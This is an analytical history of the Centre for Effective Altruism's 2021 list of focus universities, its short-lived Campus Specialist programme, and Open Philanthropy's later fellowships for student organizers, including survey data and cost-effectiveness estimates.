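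CEA expected to reopen applications around January 2021 but gave no further update until 8 March, when it apologized and said they were still closed. Several group leaders complained. CEA still thought it had been right not to reopen, but accepted that it should have told them much sooner. In May it reopened to new applications and restricted its university grants to 17 focus universities.

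## The list of 17 focus universities, 2021

In May 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) named the universities where it would pay organizers. Thirteen were in the United States, three in Britain and one in Hong Kong. Only four of them had a Community Building Grant at the time.

| Place | On a CEA grant in May 2021 | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harvard, Stanford | Brown, Caltech, Columbia, Georgetown, MIT, Princeton, Swarthmore, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Yale |
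| Britain | Oxford, Cambridge | London School of Economics |
| Hong Kong | – | University of Hong Kong |

Brown, Yale and MIT had received grants in 2020, but these had apparently run out. Until then, being a focus university had mainly meant extra calls with CEA staff and the chance to try new programmes first. It now also determined who could apply to CEA for pay, at both undergraduate and graduate level.

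### How CEA chose the universities

CEA's main criterion was a university's record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. CEA also gave some weight to university rankings, location in a region whose global influence was growing quickly, the student group's record and the quality of the group's plans. It published no scores, so outsiders could not tell how much each criterion counted or which universities had narrowly missed the list.

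A record of famous graduates changes slowly, since most Nobel winners and senior politicians left university decades ago. It also measures influence, which people can use well or badly. It doesn't show how much graduates owe to what they were taught and how much to advantages they arrived with, but this hardly mattered to CEA, which was looking for promising students rather than good teaching.

CEA presumably chose the University of Hong Kong partly because of the criterion about regions, but it did not apply that criterion very far. The list had no Indian university, although India was the only country CEA felt confident calling a high priority for growing the movement's presence worldwide.

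The same announcement named 16 cities and countries for grants. CEA had chosen the universities for the potential of students it had not yet met, but it chose these places because they already had the most highly engaged EAs. About half of the places had no paid organizer. One reader agreed with prioritizing top universities but thought the choice of cities was backwards, because the largest groups must already have had capable leaders. He suggested Seattle, Austin, Warsaw, Moscow and Copenhagen. CEA agreed that Austin and Warsaw might have as much potential as Stockholm and Prague, but wanted to support the largest communities first.

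None of the criteria mentioned AI or any other cause. Another reader proposed UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and Cornell, partly for their strength in AI, and CEA offered to look into what their undergraduates had gone on to do. An organization that mainly wanted AI researchers would probably have put Carnegie Mellon near the top.

### Where the other groups went for money

CEA referred organizers of other groups to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which until then had not paid people to run local groups. Buck Shlegeris, one of the fund's managers, took charge of these applications. The fund would usually ask for CEA's opinion but make its own decisions, and CEA expected the two organizations' criteria to be similar. Of the 16 groups CEA was funding, 13 were on one of its two lists, and the other three kept their current grants.

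The list therefore set priorities without barring anyone from funding. Every group could still ask CEA for advice and for money to cover running costs such as books, room hire and websites. When a reader later asked whether focus universities would get all of its attention, CEA replied that they received about half of the groups team's attention and less than half of its grant money. That is still a large share for 17 universities, given that CEA hoped to support more than 200.

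It is harder to judge how well the fund served everyone else. *EA Infrastructure Fund November 2021 grant recommendations* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports 42 grants worth $1.7 million between May and August. The fund approved 71% of applications, not counting those it rejected at first sight or that applicants withdrew. But the grants also paid for things like forecasting tournaments and a philosopher's time to write books, so the approval rate is a poor guide to an organizer's chances. At least one grant went to a focus university's group, EA Cambridge, which received $50,450 to pay ten people on a summer research programme.

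The fund was also running out of money. It expected to give away more than $5 million in 2021, but had received only $1.4 million in donations by November. Its managers kept applications open and hoped that Open Philanthropy, which had already given $500,000, would cover most of the gap. An organizer outside the 17 could therefore receive money from the same donor as one at Harvard, though the funding was less certain.

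Daniel and colleagues also planned to assess local groups of every kind, including those about existential risk, animals or rationality. Students who cared about existential risk but not effective altruism therefore had somewhere to apply a year before FTX collapsed.

One reader asked why CEA had handed groups over to the fund instead of hiring more staff. CEA replied that hiring also took staff time. It expected full-time work at universities to require different skills and support than work in cities, and wanted to learn what was needed in a few places before expanding. It thought this would let it grow faster in the long run, and expected to add universities as its capacity increased. The reader doubted that concentrating on a few places would speed anything up, and worried that talented people elsewhere would have no clear way into the work.

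### Open Philanthropy's survey of 217 people

CEA cited no data when it announced the list. It later cited data from an Open Philanthropy survey in the advertisement for its Campus Specialist programme, which used the same universities. Open Philanthropy had run the survey between September and November 2020. Eli Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy wanted to learn what had brought people into longtermist work, so that it could make better grants to increase the number of people doing it.

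Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people who were doing longtermist work or interested in it, and who they thought were likely to have very valuable careers. As a guide, advisers were to ask themselves whether they would give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organization to stop some magical force from keeping the person out of the field. Their opinion of the person also had to have risen substantially since mid-2017. Claire Zabel then adjusted the list using her own judgement and that of a few others.

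Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a very high rate for a survey that probably took about three hours. Each respondent received $200 or had it donated to charity. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at age 20.

The survey asked how each of 34 influences had affected the person's ability to do good. These included organizations, books, websites and local EA groups. Rose turned the answers into "impact points":

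| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Slightly helped | 1 |
| Helped | 3 |
| Helped a lot (up to three influences) | 10 |
| Slightly hindered | −1 |
| Hindered | −3 |
| Hindered a lot (up to three influences) | −10 |

One person whom a group had helped a lot therefore counted as much as ten it had slightly helped. When someone ticked more than one answer, Rose took the average. For example, a person who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" counted for (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point.

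There were two versions of the total. The unweighted version added up everyone's points. In the weighted version, Rose first multiplied each person's points by a number representing the expected value of that person's career, so someone with a weight of 100 counted twice as much as someone with a weight of 50. Advisers assigned these weights after reading career summaries, and many of the weights were guesses. Most were below 100, but a few were much larger.

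Rose read the answers to work out which local group each person meant. Of the 217 people, 155 had had some contact with a group, and they mentioned 66 groups in all. The points were distributed as follows, though some rows overlap.

| Groups | Share of groups' points, unweighted | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top universities | 56% | 61% |
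| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The last row is the source of CEA's claim that groups at four universities were responsible for 40% to 55% of the impact of groups of any kind. Harvard's share combines four groups, including the undergraduate one.

### What the four universities' share amounts to

The percentages in that table are shares of the credit given to groups, which was a small part of the total. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel wrote that respondents to Open Philanthropy's research had given EA groups 6% to 7% of the credit they gave to all EA and related sources. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of this went to student groups. They did not name the survey, but it was almost certainly the 2020 one, since Rose had found nearly the same split between student groups and other groups.

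If so, the two shares can be multiplied:

- Low estimate: 40% of 6% is 2.4%.
- High estimate: 55% of 7% is about 3.9%.

Groups at the four universities received about 3% of the credit points that people gave to sources connected with effective altruism. This figure is rough because Zabel did not say which measure she used, and Rose counted points for individual groups slightly differently from points for groups as a whole.

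Three points in 100 may still be good value. None of the 34 influences received more than ten, and the survey did not account for cost. A few student groups run mostly by volunteers could easily have achieved more per dollar than a large organization with twice their score. Groups also did better on other measures. When Rose asked people to name the most important influences in their lives before showing them the list, they mentioned EA groups more often than any of the other 33.

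CEA mentioned this result too, and said that the answers were spread widely. But it did not give the overall share for groups, so a reader could easily have concluded that four student groups had produced about half of the movement's most promising people.

### How far the survey supports the list

The four universities with such a large share were the same four that already had CEA grants in May 2021. The other 13 were the new additions, and the survey provides much less evidence about them. Open Philanthropy's 15 top universities did not include Berkeley. Adding it raises the group's share of the weighted points to 65%, which leaves about 12% for the top universities outside the leading four. University groups everywhere else received about 11%. There were probably more of those groups, so each may have done less on average, but this is a weak basis for favouring Princeton or Columbia over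 a good state university.

The groups' ages explain part of the gap. Some groups at top universities began only in 2016 or later, while the leading four were much older. Rose thought that most of the influences people reported dated from 2015 to 2018. Weighting probably increased the older groups' advantage, because people who had been in the field longer tended to receive higher weights. Pay for organizers can't explain much of the lead, because CEA had not offered it before February 2018, although the four groups were among the best supported by the time CEA cited the survey. Oxford's students, however, had CEA and other EA organizations nearby throughout the period.

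Stanford is an odd case because, by CEA's account, its group was nearly dormant for a few years from 2016, in the middle of the period that the survey covered best. Its points must have come largely from the strong group of 2015 or from the revival a few years later. Either way, they probably depended heavily on a few particular students.

Open Philanthropy's choice of respondents could have affected the result in a more basic way. Rose acknowledged that the process missed people the advisers did not know. Someone who had been active in EA at Oxford or Stanford was more likely to know the advisers than someone who had done equally good work after attending a university with no EA group. Some advisers also worked for organizations that the survey asked about. Since nearly everyone surveyed was a success, the survey could not measure how many students a group had put off.

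The credit was also self-reported. Respondents told a major funder of the movement what had helped them, and the funder could identify them. Rose suspected that when asked whether an organization had helped them, some people instead answered whether they liked it. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named one organization, work or forum as a top influence in the open question, then ranked a different one above it after seeing the list. A fair number had also founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group may well have drawn them further in, but people willing to run one were already unusually committed.

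The survey is better evidence that future longtermists were concentrated at certain universities than that groups had brought them in. About 8% of respondents had taken their first degree at Oxford, 8% at Cambridge and 7% at MIT. Since MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates and the other two about 12,000 each, an MIT student was more than twice as likely to appear in the survey. Yet MIT's group was not among the leading four. Rose thought groups might be able to have much more impact at MIT and Princeton. But students there may already have been entering the field by other routes, in which case a larger group would have added less.

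Bergal and Zabel also concluded from the differences between top universities that moderate differences in the quality of organizers could greatly affect a group's results. If that is right, a funder should care at least as much about who runs a group as about where it is.

### Objections from readers

Most of the criticism of the list came in comments on CEA's advertisement for Campus Specialists. A German reader doubted that universities differ enough for a ranking to mean much. A defender of the list replied that American universities differ far more than German ones, and that the average student at one of the best might score a standard deviation higher on the SAT, the main admissions test, than the average student at the 50th best. The German reader had not known this and accepted it.

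Another commenter agreed that Germany had few clearly leading universities, except in particular subjects, such as mathematics at Bonn. This could be a reason to spend less on German campuses, since the best students would be spread across many of them. But the commenter doubted that the effect was large, because Germany and Australia, which also has a fairly flat university hierarchy, already had many effective altruists for their populations.

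The German reader's other point was that departments within a university vary in quality. The defender of the list accepted that the University of Illinois is probably better at computer science than most of the Ivy League, but argued that famous universities still attract many of the best students in every subject. This is a reasonable answer for undergraduates, but much weaker for the doctoral students CEA's list also covered, because they choose a department and often a supervisor.

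Readers argued about how concentrated Nobel prizes are at the top universities. The reader who brought up the prizewinners from outside the top 100 had studied at both Penn State and Princeton. In reply, one commenter imagined the prizes divided equally between the top ten universities, the next 90 and all the rest, which would give each university in the top ten about nine times as many prizes as each of the next 90.

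That calculation counts universities and ignores their size. It also uses a very high standard, and as the Penn State graduate pointed out, nobody needs a Nobel prize to be a useful effective altruist. How high the standard is makes a big difference. Suppose ability at two universities follows bell curves of equal width, with averages one standard deviation apart. The table shows the stronger university's advantage at three standards, each measured from the weaker university's average.

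| Standard | Students above it, stronger university | Students above it, weaker university | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 50% | 16% | About 3 |
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 2.3% | About 7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.13% | About 17 |

If the weaker university were five times as large, it would have more students above the lowest standard and fewer above the other two. CEA chose its universities by looking at Nobel winners and politicians, who are extremely rare, but it expected an organizer to produce eight to ten highly engaged people a year. A large state university might have done just as well for that purpose.

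An organizer there would need a way to find the right students. The Penn State graduate suggested honors colleges, which are selective programs within large public universities. Students at Penn State's honors college had test scores similar to those at Princeton. The college had about half as many students as Princeton but more than Swarthmore, which was on the list. Another reader noted that Goldman Sachs had begun recruiting from a public honors college in New York because it no longer wanted to rely on the same few dozen universities. He was happy with CEA's first choices but hoped that public universities would make up a good part of the next set.

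Similar test scores don't settle the matter, because CEA's main criterion was influence, not just ability. Zabel had also praised top universities for their density of people who would become very influential, and the Penn State graduate conceded that students at state universities might have less wealth and fewer political connections. A group looking for future senators and major donors therefore has a good reason to prefer Yale to an equally able honors college, but a group looking for researchers has much less reason to. CEA wanted both kinds of people, and its list did not distinguish between them.

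Other readers objected that the list had no universities in Australia, Canada, Singapore, New Zealand or continental Europe. One commenter thought this set a higher bar for some nationalities, because it is much harder for a French or German student to get into Oxford or Harvard than for a British or American one. She suggested ETH Zurich, Toronto, the National University of Singapore, Copenhagen and Melbourne, among others. She also said world rankings favoured English-speaking countries, but largely withdrew this after someone challenged her and she rechecked the Shanghai ranking. Nobody really answered her point about nationality, which did not depend on the rankings.

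CEA responded that it had considered graduates' careers as well as rankings, and that it supported other universities in other ways. It was still comparing how many highly engaged EAs each kind of support produced per member of staff, and would use the results to decide whether to add universities to the list. For now, it thought the choice of universities made little practical difference. Most of the 17 did not yet have a Campus Specialist, and applicants did not need to have studied at the university where they would work, so a good candidate would have plenty of options. This was a fair answer for anyone able to move to Britain or the United States, but it was of little use to a student who wanted to build a group at home.

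## The Campus Specialist programme and its closure, 2021 to 2022

On 14 December 2021 CEA advertised for "Campus Specialists", full-time employees who would each build up a group at one of the 17 focus universities. The job replaced Community Building Grants for university groups, and a few people had been doing it since the autumn. CEA announced the end of the programme less than four months later, on 13 April 2022, according to the dates in the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry.

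### The job

CEA designed the Campus Specialist job to fix what organizers had disliked about the grants, by offering them employment instead. CEA admitted that some had felt they could lose both their income and a meaningful career if they failed to meet "certain opaque standards". Others had received only part-time funding and had to take a second job. CEA apologized for both problems.

CEA promised specialists two years' work but asked them to commit to only one academic year. If it dismissed someone early for poor performance, it would pay six months' salary. A specialist with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States, or £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain, depending on location. The American pay was about twice the $35,000 CEA had offered full-time organizers in 2018 for a year's living costs. Specialists would also get health insurance, a £2,000 training budget,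 flights to conferences and a desk in Oxford when they visited.

Specialists could spend 30% of their working hours on something else, such as research, a start-up or applications to graduate school, because CEA wanted them to have good options after the two years. A "full-time" specialist therefore had to spend about three and a half days a week on campus work. Students could take paid internships, part-time during their degrees or for longer hours in a vacation or a semester off.

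According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Campus Specialist* advertisement, a specialist would plan the group's strategy, manage interns and volunteers, try new ways of producing highly engaged EAs, and share the results with other campuses. The best could become "Campus Directors", with higher pay and full-time staff under them. Most recruits would need to start by June 2022.

Specialists could run a general EA group or, according to the advertisement, "focus entirely on any priority area", such as existential risk or animal welfare. CEA suggested a bootcamp in AI safety and machine learning as one possibility. It was therefore ready to pay for campus work on AI safety eleven months before FTX collapsed, although it still wanted students to apply the principles of effective altruism to their careers.

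### A dozen Campus Centres

CEA wanted each specialist to turn a student group into a Campus Centre, with an office, a full-time team, dozens of engaged students and support for people interested in different causes. It aimed to have at least a dozen centres by 2024, each helping at least eight people a year start careers working on what CEA considered the world's most important problems.

A dozen centres would have produced about 96 such people a year. Benjamin Todd estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) that the movement had about 2,600 committed members, so the centres would have added just under 4% to that number each year. The comparison is rough because Todd relied on how engaged people said they were in a survey, while CEA also judged their reasoning and career plans.

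CEA told applicants that they could be managing "a multi-million dollar budget within three years". When a reader asked what the money was for, a member of the team replied that CEA would fund a specialist who had a good use for $3 million a year in 2025, and that a specialist would probably find one. The money might pay for a staff of ten, scholarships, large retreats, summer research fellowships, seed money for students' projects or a building where students could work. One group already wanted to spend about $1 million a year, partly on online programmes for people elsewhere.

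At $3 million each, a dozen centres would have cost $36 million a year, about a twelfth of what Todd estimated the whole movement was spending each year on all its causes. If the centres only just met their targets, this would have come to $375,000 per person. The slides for a talk about the same plan, *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, compare it with corporate recruitment and give an unsourced figure of about $1 million per campus per year for the consulting firm McKinsey.

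Such budgets seemed reasonable in 2021 because the movement had more money than people to use it, and a programme like this could use the money to recruit able staff. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion and were giving away only about 1% of it a year. Over a third of the $46 billion was the wealth of FTX's founders, which he warned could easily fall by 80%.

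### CEA's estimate of a specialist's value

CEA calculated that ten recruits, each creating $2 million of additional value a year for 40 years, would have a present value of "around $80 million" at a discount rate of 20%. The standard formula for a constant yearly amount is

present value = *N* × *v* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*) / *r*

where *N* is the number of people, *v* is the value each creates in a year, *r* is the discount rate and *T* is the length of a career in years. With CEA's 20% rate and 40-year career, the part after *v* comes to almost exactly 5, and ten people at $2 million each create $20 million a year. Slightly different readings of the assumptions give different totals:

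- **Standard annuity, with the first year's value arriving after one year:** $20 million × 5 = about $100 million.
- **The same, delayed by one further year:** $100 million ÷ 1.2 = about $83 million.
- **Each year worth 80% of the year before, starting next year:** $20 million × 4 = $80 million.

CEA did not show its working, but its answer closely matches the third calculation. CEA therefore probably took "20%" to mean losing a fifth of the value each year, which is strictly a discount rate of 25%.

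A longer delay matters much more. If recruits needed three further years to finish their degrees, the standard total would fall to about $58 million. If they then spent five years on a doctorate that had no value in itself, it would fall to $23 million. CEA mentioned "some delay" but did not say how long. But its discount rate was very high, and a rate of 10% would raise the standard total to nearly $200 million.

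The bigger uncertainties are how much each person's work is worth and how many of the ten would have done it anyway. CEA's $2 million came from an estimate for the most impactful roles, while Todd's estimate for the movement's active members overall was $50,000 to $500,000 a year each. The table applies the standard formula to ten recruits, varying the value of their work and the share who took it up because of the programme.

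| Value per person per year | All because of the programme | Half | One in five | One in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (CEA) | $100 million | $50 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| $500,000 (80,000 Hours, high) | $25 million | $12.5 million | $5 million | $1.2 million |
| $50,000 (80,000 Hours, low) | $2.5 million | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |

CEA's "several-fold" reduction for counterfactuals might correspond to the one-in-five column, which gives $20 million, still an excellent return on a $3 million budget. Using Todd's range for the value per person instead of CEA's figure divides that by another 4 to 40. At the low end, the programme would be worth $500,000 a year, and a campus with a $3 million budget would lose most of that money unless it produced far more than ten people. CEA's estimate therefore depends mostly on the value it assigns to each person.

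It matters much less for a single organizer. A salary of $80,000 is well below even the $500,000 in the low case, so hiring one specialist is justified under some assumptions that would not justify a large Campus Centre. This comparison leaves out other expenses and whatever else the specialist could have done with the time.

CEA's $2 million figure would be reasonable for someone in one of the best roles, but CEA applied it to all ten recruits. If one of them reached such a role and the other nine each created $500,000 a year, the standard total would be about $32 million before any counterfactual adjustment. CEA believed that impact is heavy-tailed, which suggests that a typical group of ten would look more like this. The figure could still have been right if CEA meant it as an average raised by a few exceptional people.

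The high discount rate makes this problem worse, because it gives most weight to the first few years of work, when most recruits would be in junior jobs. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, leaders of EA organizations valued filling a junior job, rather than leaving it empty, at about $272,000 on average, and hiring their first choice rather than their second at about $89,000. The second figure is more relevant when a recruit takes a job that someone else would have done nearly as well. If these figures cover a hire's whole time in the job, ten junior hires would be worth between $0.9 million and $2.7 million to their employers. The survey may understate the value of hires in 2021, because it came after FTX's collapse, when money was scarcer and organizations therefore valued a hire at fewer dollars.

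A second counterfactual was how many people a campus would have produced without a specialist. The best campuses already produced nearly ten a year, so a new specialist there could not take credit for all of the next ten. Some would have come through the existing group, whose volunteers would have run the introductory course anyway. A specialist at a university with no working group could claim more of the credit, but would probably have needed some time to reach ten.

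### Doubts about money, staff and careers

Most readers welcomed the programme, including several who criticized parts of it. A commenter from One for the World, which asks students to pledge part of their future income to effective charities, calculated that CEA might spend $17 million to $54 million a year at 17 universities, which would make it far larger than any other EA organization on campus. The commenter worried that this money would add to an existing imbalance between causes if most of it favoured longtermism, and that the budget could make the programme dominant even if it worked badly.

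The same commenter pointed out that CEA was planning to spend all this on a method without a track record. CEA partly conceded this, telling another reader it was still in "exploration mode" and wanted specialists to try new things and compare the results with the usual model. That is a sensible way to experiment, but it fits less well with a target of a dozen centres within about three years, since CEA would have had to start building most of them before it knew which kind worked.

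The other reader suggested comparing the results with those of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and supports student groups. CEA replied that the two organizations probably had different goals, so their growth might be hard to compare. It therefore compared its campuses mainly with one another.

He also asked whether millions of dollars on one campus would do more good than building the movement in ten countries. CEA thought this was the wrong comparison because it was already supporting groups in at least ten countries. It preferred to compare a campus with the least valuable thing that the movement's donors would otherwise fund, and was "pretty confident" that some specialists could do more good than that. This was a low standard because donors had billions of dollars to give. It also didn't account for CEA's limited staff time. However much money donors had,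 staff who managed a specialist in Boston had less time for Oslo or Delhi.

On staffing, he worried that CEA hired through personal networks at universities near its headquarters. He said that employing a small group from elite universities might set the organization's character and make it unrepresentative of a movement that could grow worldwide. CEA replied that about 14 of the roughly 18 full-time staff it had hired in the past year had applied through an open round. Another commenter doubted that CEA had turned away good candidates because they lacked an Oxford or Cambridge degree, and argued that successful movements usually have leaders with a common culture.

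Open applications are a fair answer to the charge of favouritism, but they don't show how varied the successful applicants were. In a follow-up comment, one person called the question about CEA's long-term character the most interesting one and complained that CEA had skipped it. The commenter's national group almost didn't apply for funding because the websites for CEA's grants and the EA Infrastructure Fund both suggested it was ineligible, but it applied to the Infrastructure Fund anyway and succeeded.

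CEA more readily accepted criticism of its evidence that organizing helps people's careers. Its advertisement had answered sceptics by naming five former organizers who now worked in the movement. A reader objected that a large share of committed effective altruists had once run a group, so it would be strange if none of them had good jobs. He added that enthusiasm and hard work could explain both the organizing and the later success. He had run a group himself and thought it had hardly helped his career. He still agreed with CEA's conclusion, and expected to recommend the job to someone that day. CEA promised to make the passage more careful.

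It also quoted Buck Shlegeris, the EA Infrastructure Fund manager, on university groups with fewer than two full-time organizers. He thought there was an 80% chance that the best use of a suitable student's time at university included at least a year of full-time work on their group. *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities* has an almost identical sentence, without a name, that puts the chance at "more than a 50%". Both numbers are personal judgements, presented without data about what happened to organizers.

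When a reader asked about the drawbacks, CEA advised people not to apply if they wanted a clear structure, were uncomfortable talking about effective altruism, or had a rare opportunity elsewhere, such as a co-founder and seed funding for a company. It also said that an applicant might take the place of someone better at the job.

### The University Group Accelerator Program

While recruiting specialists, CEA also ran a cheaper programme for new groups, open to universities outside the 17. The University Group Accelerator Program gave organizers regular calls, a sample semester timetable, and help with posters, stalls and the introductory fellowship. It also paid them a stipend and covered their groups' expenses.

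The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) tried it with seven groups in autumn 2021: Berkeley, Georgetown, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech, Williams and Brigham Young University's Idaho campus. Only Berkeley and Georgetown were focus universities. According to its *CEA Groups Q4 21 and Q1 22 update*, 105 students finished a fellowship, an average of 15 per group. Thirty groups, including one at IIIT Delhi, joined in spring 2022, with more than 60 organizers between them.

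CEA reported a few encouraging early results: one organizer took the Giving What We Can pledge, three attended a winter programme and one joined a machine learning bootcamp. It did not report how many of the 105 students became highly engaged, so the accelerator cannot be compared with a Campus Specialist on the measure CEA cared about most.

### Why CEA closed the programme

CEA's groups team was trying to serve organizers at focus universities, people starting new university groups, and organizers of city or national groups. The head of the team concluded that it was doing too much. Requests from focus universities had more than tripled in a year, so the team kept hiring to handle applications, calls and retreats. This left little time to visit campuses or test new ideas.

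The team decided what to drop based on its own record and who else was working in each area. CEA rated its work with new groups and with cities and countries as strong, and its support for established university groups as "good but not excellent". Other organizations were also more active in supporting established groups. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund them, and CEA thought Open Philanthropy would be better at helping a few become substantial independent organizations. The Global Challenges Project, which ran programmes for student organizers, could provide some of the support.

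The design of the job contributed to the programme's problems. Organizers had asked for better management and more stable careers, and CEA had responded by hiring them and giving them a weekly call with a manager. The remote calls helped less than CEA had hoped. A manager in another city could not easily see how a talk had gone or which volunteers were losing interest. CEA also thought that leading this work might require someone who had already built a successful Campus Centre, which hardly anyone had yet done.

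Experiments were also slow, because hiring for a Campus Centre took six months and finding out whether a new measure of success was useful took at least a semester. CEA concluded that it should have tested its services on a smaller scale and interviewed organizers sooner.

CEA said that some members of the focus university team had interests that seemed to belong outside the groups team, including "direct AI safety field building". This is a small piece of evidence that people who had been building general EA groups were already drawn towards AI safety in the spring of 2022.

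CEA also admitted that it had probably discouraged others from experimenting at focus universities, because it seemed to "own" the whole area. The commenter from One for the World had feared that CEA's money would crowd out other organizations. CEA's account suggests that its reputation had begun to crowd them out before most of the money arrived.

On 7 April, six days before the closure, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported an internal comparison that made the focus universities look less exceptional. CEA judged that EA Israel, one of its strongest national groups, had about as much impact as EA Oxford, one of its strong university groups. It gave no figures, and a comparison of two groups is weak evidence. But Oxford had been among the best-supported groups for years, and if a national group could match it, CEA had a good reason to keep its national programme.

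### What organizers said about CEA's support

CEA judged the quality of its support partly from two surveys from January 2022. One covered full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, and the other people from newer focus university groups who had attended a CEA summit. Respondents to both surveys rated the support they had received from 1 to 7.

| Organizers | Average for CEA's support | Average for others' support |
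|---|---|---|
| Full-time, at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| At newer focus university groups | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The others included the Global Challenges Project, the Stanford group, and Lightcone, which ran a winter retreat. Full-time organizers found calls with people outside CEA more useful than calls with CEA staff. Organizers of newer groups preferred longer or more narrowly focused events to CEA's short retreats.

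CEA gave several reasons for caution in interpreting its low average. It had asked full-time organizers about 13 kinds of CEA support but eight kinds from elsewhere, and dividing its work into more categories may have lowered the average. Some of its retreats were for less committed organizers, so full-time organizers had little reason to value them. A low average might also be acceptable if each service was very useful to a few people and easy for the rest to ignore.

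The first survey was probably very small. Full-time organizers' ratings of CEA's services added up to 246 points, and their ratings of everyone else's services to 201. If the reported averages are simple means, these totals imply about 59 ratings for CEA and 39 for the others, which five people could have given. In a survey that small, one unhappy organizer could account for much of the gap between the averages, although the second survey found a similar gap.

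The organizers also rated help from funders, including Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and Shlegeris of the EA Infrastructure Fund. Organizers could answer anonymously, but gratitude for a recent grant may still have raised their ratings, and funding was one of the things they found most useful. CEA was also a funder, so this probably affected both sides of the comparison.

CEA used different measures as evidence that it did better elsewhere. For the accelerator, it cited a rating of 9.1 out of 10 and mentioned the 32 groups it had supported, but 9.1 was also the score from the autumn pilot, which had only seven groups. For city and national groups, it cited a rise from +28 to +65 in net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not recommend it. In February, CEA had published a post titled "Why CEA has stopped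 using Net Promoter Score". The surveys support the claim that others helped established groups more, but not the claim that CEA helped other kinds of group better, because none of these numbers can be compared directly with 4.2 out of 7.

### Results and the question of FTX

CEA reported that in roughly the second half of 2021, the focus university team assessed more than 50 funding applications, answered 200 requests for calls and hosted 125 people at retreats. CEA believed that at least ten people who became part-time organizers at top universities would not have done so otherwise. The team also helped start groups at several focus universities and supported others when their leaders left.

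These figures are mostly counts of work done. CEA did not say how many highly engaged EAs the team had helped produce, or how the universities differed. Most new specialists would not have started until the summer, so the programme closed before anyone could tell whether two years of full-time work would turn a student group into a Campus Centre.

*Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, published anonymously that September, argued that CEA had repeatedly taken on more than its staff could manage and had rarely published evaluations that would have helped others learn from the results. It also said that things had improved since 2019. CEA's *Our mistakes* dates the problem of "running too many projects" to 2016–2020, but CEA gave much the same explanation for closing the Campus Specialist programme in 2022. This time it acted fairly quickly and published its survey scores even though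 they were unflattering.

CEA denied that it had lost confidence in the universities. It called the closure a "tactical shift" in who provided the money, "not a signal about impact", and later added to the job advertisement that the case for top universities was still very strong. Its stated reasons are consistent with this, since nearly all of them concern CEA's own staff and services. But the new Open Philanthropy fellowship was open to organizers at any university, so the 17 universities lost their priority for funding, even though everyone involved still praised them.

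When CEA gave up the focus universities, it was short of staff time and good managers, not money. FTX's collapse cannot explain the closure, because CEA ended the programme almost seven months before its first Forum post about the crisis, dated 10 November 2022. FTX was still funding CEA in the months between. By August, CEA had received nearly $14 million from the FTX Future Fund, as well as more than $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy over the years, according to the *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry.

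## Open Philanthropy pays organizers at any university, 2022 to 2025

Open Philanthropy replaced CEA's Campus Specialist jobs with two programmes, neither of which used a list of universities. The University Organizer Fellowship paid people to run student groups, usually part-time. The Century Fellowship gave two years of much more generous support to a few people early in their careers, some of them organizers. By the time Bergal and Zabel explained both programmes in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had already assessed dozens of organizers.

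### What the fellowships offered

The University Organizer Fellowship could cover an organizer's time, a group's expenses or both. The group could be about effective altruism, longtermism, rationality, forecasting, AI safety or another subject that Open Philanthropy thought relevant to the long-run future. EA groups that cared mainly about present-day problems were also eligible. Unlike CEA, Open Philanthropy did not ask students to apply the principles of effective altruism.

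Open Philanthropy also offered no mentoring or retreats, at least at first, and referred organizers to CEA's accelerator, the Global Challenges Project and EA Cambridge. It listed several jobs that nobody was clearly doing, such as writing good materials for non-EA groups and sending people to help new organizers in person at the start of the year. Others could apply for money to do these jobs, but Open Philanthropy intended to be strict about whom it funded, since bad advice could waste organizers' time or do harm.

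Fellows were not employees, and most received their stipend as a lump sum. By December 2024 Open Philanthropy listed these typical rates, which were somewhat lower than earlier ones:

| Organizer | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, part-time | $21–27 an hour | £15–19 an hour |
| Anyone else, part-time | $25–32 an hour | £18–23 an hour |
| Full-time | $5,500–7,000 a month | £4,000–5,000 a month |

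Full-time organizers could be paid up to 25% more if the work needed technical expertise, and those in the United States also got $10,000 a year for health insurance. Group expenses were commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. Fellows could spend a tenth of their paid time on study, such as reading machine learning papers.

Most grants were for 15 hours a week or less. Asya Bergal, one of five staff who assessed applications, encouraged anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester to apply, including people who would have done the work unpaid. In Forum comments under the username abergal, she said that people generally did better work when they were paid. She also thought that paying organizers would show other students that funders valued organizing and that organizing did not require huge sacrifices.

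Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship* describes a much larger package. Fellows received at least $100,000 a year, $10,000 a year for personal development, and seed funding for new organizations with up to five full-time collaborators. Those who worked with student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for the groups' expenses. Open Philanthropy chose fellows for their aptitude, ambition and commitment, and did not hold them to the plans in their applications. Fellows could do research or start a publishing company instead of running a student group.

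Open Philanthropy closed the Century Fellowship to new applicants on 14 September 2023. It had come to believe that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost every case.

### Who received the money

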